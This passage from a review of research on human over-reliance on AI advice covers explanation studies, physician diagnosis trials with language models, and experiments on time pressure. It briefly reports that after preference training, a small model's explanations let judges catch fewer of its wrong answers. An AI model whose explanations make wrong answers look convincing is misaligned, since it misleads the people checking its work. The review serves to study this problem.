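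The last column shows false trust, the paper's own measure, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It can fall when people accept more correct answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, as happened with full traces. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

Arguments for and against produced the lowest over-reliance, in line with the earlier fact-checking results. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a seven-point gap.

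People seem to have used their understanding of a trace as a clue to whether the AI's answer was correct. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. People may therefore have become more cautious when a trace confused them and too confident when it seemed clear.

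### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In their theory, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task without it.

A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a right answer is worth B, the AI is wrong with probability e, and careful checking always finds the mistake. Checking is then worth e × B per task. If it takes effort d without an explanation and effort c with one, the explanation changes what people do only when

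c < e × B < d

If e × B is greater than d, people check anyway. If it is less than c, checking isn't worthwhile even with the explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

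- In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, probably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance.
- When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation. Following the list took too much effort.
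- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- Over-reliance was lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. With an error share of 20%, checking was worth about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected from the theory that the highlighted path would help in medium-sized mazes too, but it made no clear difference there.

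The theory also fits some of the results with language models. Comparing 213 million with 430 million takes a moment, and people followed fewer wrong answers when they could make that comparison. Opening a source took about a minute, and most people didn't open one. In a separate study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT checked sources far more often, in about 64% of cases. Being watched may have made a right answer matter more to them.

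The explanations of the grade and income predictions gave people nothing easy to check. They mostly repeated facts from the table, and no fact in the table could prove that a student would pass. The theory correctly predicts that such explanations won't reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't explain why people followed wrong predictions more often with an explanation than without one.

A likely reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable. In the experiment with Theta, 28 people wrote that they had rejected answers because the answers had no explanation. An explanation can lower the error share that people assume in the formula, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. The list of directions in the maze study did not have this effect, perhaps because it was too tedious to make the AI seem reliable.

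The experiment by Irons and colleagues on extracted answers is harder to reconcile with the theory. Model-written support increased over-reliance even though it was quick to read, and there were early signs that it did more harm when answers were complex, where the theory expects explanations to help most. Larger rewards don't always reduce over-reliance either, since a bonus for accuracy did not do so in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

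The main difference is probably that the maze explanations always revealed the AI's mistakes. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer usually gives reasons to believe the answer, so people can read it quickly without learning anything that would expose the error.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well explanations expose errors. In one test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. Their judgements were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, a difference that could be due to chance.

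For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used other language models as judges. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without an explanation. Their score is the judges' average accuracy across the four groups when they are given the explanations. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model that gave the answers is.

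Adding new information to the explanations improved the score, but rewriting them in a different style or adding statements of confidence did not. For maths, the new information came from comparing the explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it came from an outside fact-check.

The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because judges missed more of these models' wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models make mistakes mostly on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot. Training may also contribute. Before developers trained Tulu 3.1, a small model, to produce answers that people prefer, judges who read its explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers they had missed without them. After that training, they caught 60%.

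## Physicians diagnosing with a language model

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people judging unfamiliar material. Physicians can check a model's answer against years of training, so they might catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this with written cases, exam questions and simulated patients, because they know the right diagnosis in each.

### Two early trials with GPT-4

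Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half had only the usual references. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. They earned marks for their reasoning as well as their answer.

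In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians what to do for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to reveal a lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. Experts wrote a marking scheme that gave credit for every reasonable answer, so a score of 40% doesn't mean a physician failed.

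| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: median score | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Diagnosis: median time per case | 519 seconds | 565 seconds | – |
| Management: mean score | 43.0% | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Management: mean time per case | 802 seconds | 690 seconds | – |

In the diagnosis trial, neither the score nor the time differed significantly between the groups. The adjusted time per case was 82 seconds shorter with GPT-4, but the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds saved, a third of the time, to 31 seconds lost.

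GPT-4 alone scored 92%, far above the physicians who could consult it. The physicians may have rejected good advice, which would be under-reliance, or their prompts may have produced worse answers than the researchers' refined prompt did. The study didn't record the physicians' answers before they consulted GPT-4, so the scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The marking may also have favoured GPT-4 somewhat, because it rewarded long lists of correct findings, which a model can write in seconds.

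In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those without it and took significantly longer, by about two minutes per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model served as a "time out" in which physicians thought harder about the patient's circumstances. If so, the extra time improved the decisions, and physicians without GPT-4 might also have done better by slowing down.

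The extra time physicians spent when using GPT-4 may explain their higher scores. Scores rose by about a fifth and time by about a sixth, so physicians scored roughly three points per minute with or without GPT-4. But the trial had no group that spent the extra time without GPT-4, so it can't show that the time raised the scores, and two other explanations fit the figures equally well. Physicians with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone, so they may have repeated its points and spent the extra time reading and typing them. The marking scheme also deducted nothing for wrong answers, and Goh and colleagues concede that longer answers may have scored higher just for being longer.

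### Errors corrected and right answers lost

Neither trial can show how often GPT-4 talked a physician out of a right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured this with an answer-first experiment. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions, making 736 decisions in all. Each question had three steps:

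1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw the answer of CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model (here Llama-4 Scout) answers. CORA also showed the passages it cited, and the physician marked each one as supporting CORA's answer or not.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct every combination of answers.

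| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

Physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 answers that had been right. Only 17 of those 23 changes count as over-reliance, because CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer in the other six.

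Physicians corrected 110 of the 171 wrong first answers for which CORA gave right advice, a RAIR of 64.3%. They kept 31 of the 48 right first answers for which CORA gave wrong advice, an RSR of 64.6%, and gave up the other 35%. They therefore switched to right advice 29 percentage points more often than to wrong advice. That gap was 10 points among the crowdworkers who answered law-school questions with GPT-4o, and close to zero among the people judging hotel reviews. Dermatologists were much better at choosing when to switch.

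The physicians were still less accurate than CORA, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). Accepting every CORA answer would have corrected 67 of their wrong answers but lost the 31 right answers they kept when CORA was wrong. They made more errors by ignoring CORA's correct answers than by following its wrong ones.

These counts also show that the simple break-even formula can be far off, since it holds only if physicians working alone do equally well on the questions CORA gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Their first answers were right 73% of the time where CORA was right and 52% where it was wrong, because some questions were hard for everyone. After they saw CORA's advice, those figures were 89.6% and 33.7%, so right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18. The break-even error share is therefore 16 / (16 + 18), or about 47%, far above CORA's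 actual 12.5%. The simple formula gives 34%, because it compares both advised figures with the physicians' overall unaided accuracy of 70.8%.

CORA's answer may not account for the whole improvement. Every physician also took a second look at each question and read passages from medical guidelines, and no comparison group did both without seeing CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues also told physicians not to look anything up, so their first answers were probably worse than they would be at work.

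### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on how they had rated the citations.

| | At least one passage rated as supporting CORA | No passage rated as supporting CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: accepted CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

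Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, and in two of 25 cases when no passage did. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. A reader who takes such a passage as proof becomes more confident in a wrong answer after checking the source.

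The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the citations caused physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which physicians saw a convincing passage. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so whatever shaped the rating could also have shaped the decision. For example, a physician who was unsure of a first answer, or who immediately found CORA's answer plausible, might read an ambiguous passage generously and then switch. The instructions told physicians to rate the support regardless of whether they believed the answer, but that may be hard to do. Physicians may also have felt some pressure to choose an answer because they had just marked a passage as supporting it.

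The bottom row also includes only 48 cases. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The table also doesn't show that physicians should ignore citations. In these disagreements, they found support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so their ratings helped somewhat to tell the two apart. The 92% in the right-hand column is also less impressive than it looks. When physicians found no supporting passage, CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements and the physician in 25. Physicians mostly kept their own answers in these cases, including 23 right answers and 33 wrong ones.

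In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, lay people followed a smaller share of wrong answers when the answers included links, but most of those links led to accurate pages that could expose a mistake. CORA showed passages with an answer drawn from them, and the danger arose when the passages appeared to confirm the answer. To measure the effect of citations properly, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, match only its topic, or contradict it, and comparing these with answers that have no passages.

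### More accurate diagnoses, but no time saved

Two trials from 2026 compared physicians working with and without a language model and recorded how long they took. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex kidney cases to 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. One group worked alone, while the other named up to three diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

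Physicians had the right diagnosis among their final three in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. Completion time did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though those with GPT-5 answered each case twice. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

Before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, people in the GPT-5 group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group that never had help. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally able. A likely reason for the gap is that people put less work into a first answer when they know help is coming, which would also explain how they answered twice in the same time. If so, the 32-point rise within the group overstates what GPT-5 added, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the fairer estimate. Other answer-first experiments without a separate unaided group, including the one with CORA,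 could overstate the benefit of help for the same reason.

Physicians gave 178 wrong first answers where GPT-5 had the right one. They corrected 85 of these, a RAIR of 48%, and rejected or overlooked the right advice on the other 93.

Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 correct first answers (1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This rate of over-reliance is not comparable with CORA's 35%, because the 69 appear to be all the group's correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also correct and could not have misled anyone. If GPT-5 had been wrong in ten of the 69 cases, for example, the comparable figure would be 10%.

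Having a model follow the consultation as it happens is closer to how physicians might use one with patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran hidden from the doctor. The doctors had no other references in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

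| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among up to three | 75% | 65% |
| Mean consultation time | 364 seconds | 329 seconds |
| First diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Discernment | 25 points | 24 points |

(The last row, and the denominators of 89 and 73, come from the published counts.)

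The assistant lengthened consultations by 35 seconds, or 10.7%, and raised accuracy by 12.3 percentage points after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Over 100 consultations, doctors would spend almost an hour more and list the right diagnosis about 12 more times, which is about five extra minutes per additional correct diagnosis. That seems worthwhile for these cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. When only the doctor's first diagnosis counted, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

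Running the assistant out of doctors' sight helps separate over-reliance from mistakes they would have made anyway. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant 57% of the time when it was visible and 40% of the time when it was hidden, so most of the 57% reflects mistakes they would have made without it. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of over-reliance, though with so few cases it could be due to chance.

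Seeing the assistant's suggestions moved doctors toward its correct and incorrect diagnoses by almost the same amount, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. They became more accurate because they agreed with the assistant more often, and it was right more often than not. The pattern was similar for lay people who read a verdict on a factual claim.

Cusacovich and colleagues also checked whether the longer consultations explained the better diagnoses. When they adjusted for duration, the effect of the assistant remained significant, and diagnoses from longer consultations were not significantly more accurate. This is some evidence against the "time out" explanation, at least for diagnosis, but it isn't conclusive. Doctors probably spend longer on patients who puzzle them, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

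The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do harm on the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 8 points lower. These figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how often unassisted doctors got them right in the same experiment. Each case had only about three unassisted attempts, so a case that doctors happened to miss three times would count as very hard, and almost any other group of doctors would do better on it. The same problem affects their finding that weaker doctors gained most.

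These gains are larger than in the trial of GPT-4, perhaps because neither of the 2026 comparison groups could consult references, whereas Goh and colleagues let physicians without GPT-4 use their usual ones. Bentegeac and colleagues also describe a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians scored 75% with references alone and 82% or 85% with a model, depending on how they worked with it. The model alone scored 90%. This suggests that newer ways of working with a model improve diagnosis even when physicians have good references, though by less than the comparison with no references implies. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review by Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians diagnose better on average with a model, but the effects varied widely and there was a substantial risk that positive trials were more likely to be published.

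### Deliberately wrong advice

Language models now make so few errors that researchers have few natural ones to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers added errors deliberately. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians were given recommendations without errors, while the rest were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

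Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The abstract gives no decision times, so it is unclear whether physicians who spotted a mistake took longer to decide.

ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so many physicians may never have seen the errors. The loss was probably larger among those who consulted it.

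The researchers conclude that wrong advice worsened the physicians' performance through automation bias. Physicians given wrong advice did make worse diagnoses than those given right advice, but the trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from lacking useful help rather than from being misled. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how large that part could be. Its 60 physicians had also trained in using these models. Bentegeac and colleagues quote its results as 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points.

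That gain nearly equals the estimated loss on the altered cases. Taken at face value, this would mean that physicians given wrong advice did about as well as they would have with no advice. The comparison is rough because the trials used different cases and participants, and some physicians surely did abandon a correct diagnosis. But the 14-point drop can't be treated as the harm done by over-reliance. Measuring that harm would require a third group that got no advice, or an answer from each physician before they saw the advice.

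The course did not protect physicians completely, so Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) in Lahore tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

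This result is better than the one from colouring a model's uncertain words in answers to medical questions. A plausible reason is that the rating came from separate models, which could recognise the planted mistake. They may be less useful against natural errors, because models often find the same cases difficult and could give a green light to a mistake they share. Physicians may also come to rely on the light, because it uses the verdict of three other AIs to show them when to trust the first.

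There is little evidence yet on over-reliance with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians copied the assessments of PreA, a chatbot used before specialist consultations. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't, and the two sets did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance, because accepting a few wrong assessments would hardly change the notes as a whole.

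### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

The strongest claim that expertise helps people catch AI errors comes from the study of skin conditions whose results for lay people appeared earlier. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also tested 153 primary care physicians. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians "caught AI errors" while non-experts deferred to them.

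| | 623 lay people | 153 primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a mole is cancerous | Name up to three diagnoses for a skin condition |
| Share of AI predictions that were right | 83% | About 79% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (first diagnosis) |
| Accuracy with AI | 75.8% | About 33% |
| Effect of wrong predictions | 15 to 21 points less accurate | No significant change |

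The last row is weak evidence that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because physicians working alone named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time (third row). Even if they had accepted every wrong prediction, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11 points, compared with about 70 points for lay people. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have relied on the AI without becoming any less accurate.

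Xu and colleagues recognised that the tasks weren't comparable, so they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that experience protects against deferring to the AI. However, someone can be deferential by this definition without following the AI at all. A student who knows little about skin disease will miss the cases the AI gets wrong simply because they are hard. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. A fairer test would compare how often students and physicians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

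When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy more than any other kind of explanation did. Physicians gained least from them, about 18 points compared with 26 for a prediction alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they have already made, while lay people use it to form one.

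If that is right, physicians should be more vulnerable when they see the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. There is some evidence for this, since the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction and written explanation came first than when physicians answered first. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, perhaps because physicians who follow the AI more closely also accept more of its right answers.

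Mammograms are probably a better test of expertise, because radiologists are trained to read them and so should have more correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

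| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, only the most experienced radiologists were much more accurate than beginners, and even they were 37 percentage points less accurate than when it was right. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, and the first ones were all right, which may have made the radiologists unusually trusting. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate each group would have been without one. The most experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions better because they were better at reading mammograms or more confident in what they saw.

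## Deadlines and the time spent on each decision

Physicians in the two trials by Goh and colleagues spent roughly 9 to 13 minutes on each case. A doctor in a busy emergency department may have far less time, and a deadline could change how people use advice as well as how fast they work. Accepting an answer within seconds might also be a warning sign that someone hasn't checked it.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

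*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested deadlines with AI advice that did not come from a language model. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants looked for the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker one that still fitted the rules scored 0.5, and any other scored 0. The AI named the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.7.

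Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when the AI had not named the best medicine, even if it had named the second-best one.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one counting down the 20 minutes and the other counting down a suggested 60 seconds per alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went below zero, but nothing else happened. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, and a third answered alone before seeing the advice and could then revise.

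| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers: no AI | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
| No timers: advice before answering | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No timers: advice after answering | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Timers: no AI | 51% | 44 seconds | – |
| Timers: advice before answering | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timers: advice after answering | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

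Among people who saw the advice before answering, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. But they also increased the benefit of the advice, which raised scores by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them, because the timers lowered scores sharply among people without AI and hardly at all among people with it. The timed groups with and without AI worked at about the same speed, so a difference in speed can't explain the 23 points. The groups without AI had only about 20 people each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

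With the timers on, people who saw the advice after answering took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and over-relied on it less than people who saw it before answering. Both differences were significant, but the two-point difference in scores was not.

A 15-point drop in over-reliance has a small effect on scores because only 40% of the recommendations were worse than the best option. People therefore avoided poor advice on about six more puzzles in every 100. If the advice was the second-best medicine in half of those puzzles, and everyone who rejected the advice chose the best one, the average score would rise by only 4.5 points.

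People also complete fewer puzzles with the slower method. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice before answering completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, scoring about 22 points and missing about eight. Someone who sees it afterwards completes about 22, scoring about 17 and missing about five. The faster method suits a doctor whose remaining patients would otherwise go untreated, while the slower one is better when patients can safely wait.

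A fourth group got no advice, advice before answering, or advice after answering, chosen at random for each puzzle. With timers, these people took 43 seconds when the advice came before their answer and 66 seconds when it came after. Without timers, they took 60 and 95 seconds. Because the same people got both kinds of advice, differences in ability can't explain these gaps, but getting a mixture may change how people use each kind. Without timers, people in this group over-relied on advice shown before answering more than people who always got it that way.

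A deadline may push people towards whichever answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had answered alone usually relied less on the AI when they had little time to reconsider. When the AI's answer comes first, a hurried person is more likely to end up with that answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a small shift of this kind in pathology. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the AI's estimate) to 1 (full agreement), average agreement was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

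People can keep hurrying after a deadline is removed. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. Once people had worked with the timers, they stayed fast in the blocks without them.

### Who over-relied

Swaroop and colleagues split the people who received AI advice into halves by how much they over-relied on it. The half that over-relied less scored higher than both the people without AI and the AI alone. Under time pressure, the half that over-relied more did no better than the AI alone, but still scored well above people without AI.

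Dividing people this way almost guarantees a difference in scores, because accepting poor advice lowers the score. The division also predicted later behavior, which is a better test. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, and the differences in scores were similar.

Seeing the advice after answering helped mainly the over-reliers, and only on hard puzzles. In the timed group given a mixture of advice, they scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came before their answer and 70% when it came after. On easy puzzles, answering alone first took them longer without clearly raising their scores. The people who over-relied less did about equally well either way. These results come from an exploratory analysis of about 23 people in each half, so the true gain could be much smaller than 15 points.

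### Ten or thirty minutes with GPT-4o

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied deadlines and language model use in a longer task. They asked 393 American crowdworkers to imagine being city council members. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and each wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

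Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the essay task. In a pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Some participants could use GPT-4o throughout, some only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

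| Average essay score | First third | Throughout | Last third | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Gain from the extra time | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Zhi and colleagues conclude that having access to the model from the start helps under time pressure and harms when there is enough time, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. With ten minutes, people with access from the start scored significantly higher than people with late access, but not significantly higher than people with no access. With 30 minutes, no difference between the groups was significant.

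The result in the bottom row is firmer. People who began on their own gained much more from the extra 20 minutes than people who had the model from the start. With 30 minutes instead of ten, people without access made 2.1 more arguments that did not come from the model, while people with access throughout made only 0.07 more. People with access throughout also consulted fewer documents while writing than people without access, and afterwards remembered less of what the documents said.

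For people with 30 minutes, the one clear benefit of late access was that their essays were less one-sided, with about as many arguments as essays written without the model. Eight people who had argued only against the offer used the last ten minutes to add arguments for it that the model had also given. For people with ten minutes in total, late access left less than seven minutes to read and write alone and just over three with the model. Of these people, 38% made little or no use of the model.

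This experiment can't show how a deadline changes over-reliance on a language model, because the council's decision had no right answer and Zhi and colleagues never found GPT-4o misrepresenting a document in their tests. They also decided when people could use the model. The next section covers an experiment in which Shaw and Nave set a 30-second limit and let people choose whether to ask the model.

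### Is a quick decision a sign of over-reliance?

If people who over-rely decide faster, software could identify them from their decision times without needing the right answers. Swaroop and colleagues report that over-reliers were quicker, but their statistics are inconsistent. For the 138 people who had advice and timers, they report a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value below 0.001. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about two times in three.

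*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) looked at decision time more closely. Fifty-two people examined invented X-rays of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each creature had a bone disease. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with advice from an image classifier rather than a language model. The advice was wrong on 12 of them.

Johnson found that when a person's first-round answer was wrong and the AI was right, people who took longer in the second round gave the AI's answer less often. When the person had been right and the AI was wrong, people who took longer kept their answer more often. Johnson reports these links as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For each standard deviation of extra time, the odds of taking right advice were 0.58 times as high, and the odds of keeping a right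 answer were 3.09 times as high.

The typical RAIR and RSR in the group with low stakes show roughly what this means:

| | Typical rate | With one standard deviation more time |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 61% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer (RSR) | 42% | 69% |
| Switched to wrong advice (100% minus RSR) | 58% | 31% |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the odds ratios.)

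People who took longer switched less often after both right and wrong advice, but the drop was larger for wrong advice. They therefore seem to have judged the advice somewhat better as well as relied on it less. The odds ratio of 3.09 is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 7. Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people can judge a difficult X-ray differently when they see it again.

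Johnson also varied the stakes. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus for accuracy and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, but needed higher accuracy, and read that the disease was life-threatening. People with more at stake took longer over the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and accepted wrong advice more often. Johnson assigned the stakes at random, so this is good evidence that people can spend more time on advice without judging it better. The extra time itself may not have led them to accept more wrong advice, because worry about a serious mistake could have made them both slower and more willing to defer.

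With high stakes, the link between time and keeping right answers disappeared. Multiplying the odds ratio of 3.09 by the adjustment for high stakes, 0.32, gives 0.99, and a ratio of 1 means no link. Johnson says people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the statistical model doesn't support that.

### Why slow decisions may only look better

Even the link in the low-stakes group doesn't show that slowing people down would help, because Johnson didn't control how long anyone took. Careful people tend to be slower and may also be better at the task. Suppose they take 40 seconds and keep 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, while hasty people take 20 seconds and keep 40%. Slower decisions would then be linked to keeping twice the share of right answers, even if making the hasty people wait another 20 seconds changed none of their answers.

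Hard items also take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time. Someone puzzled by an X-ray may look at it longer and also be more willing to accept the AI's answer. Johnson's analysis allows for differences in the number of switches between people and between X-rays, but an X-ray that most people find easy can still puzzle one of them.

Rejecting advice may also be the reason a decision is slow. Accepting an answer takes one click, while overruling it means working out another.

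To separate these explanations, researchers have to set how much time people get. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with predictions about whether students would pass a class, again without a language model. After some training, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order, and couldn't move on early. The researchers had changed eight of the AI's correct predictions to wrong ones. People rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

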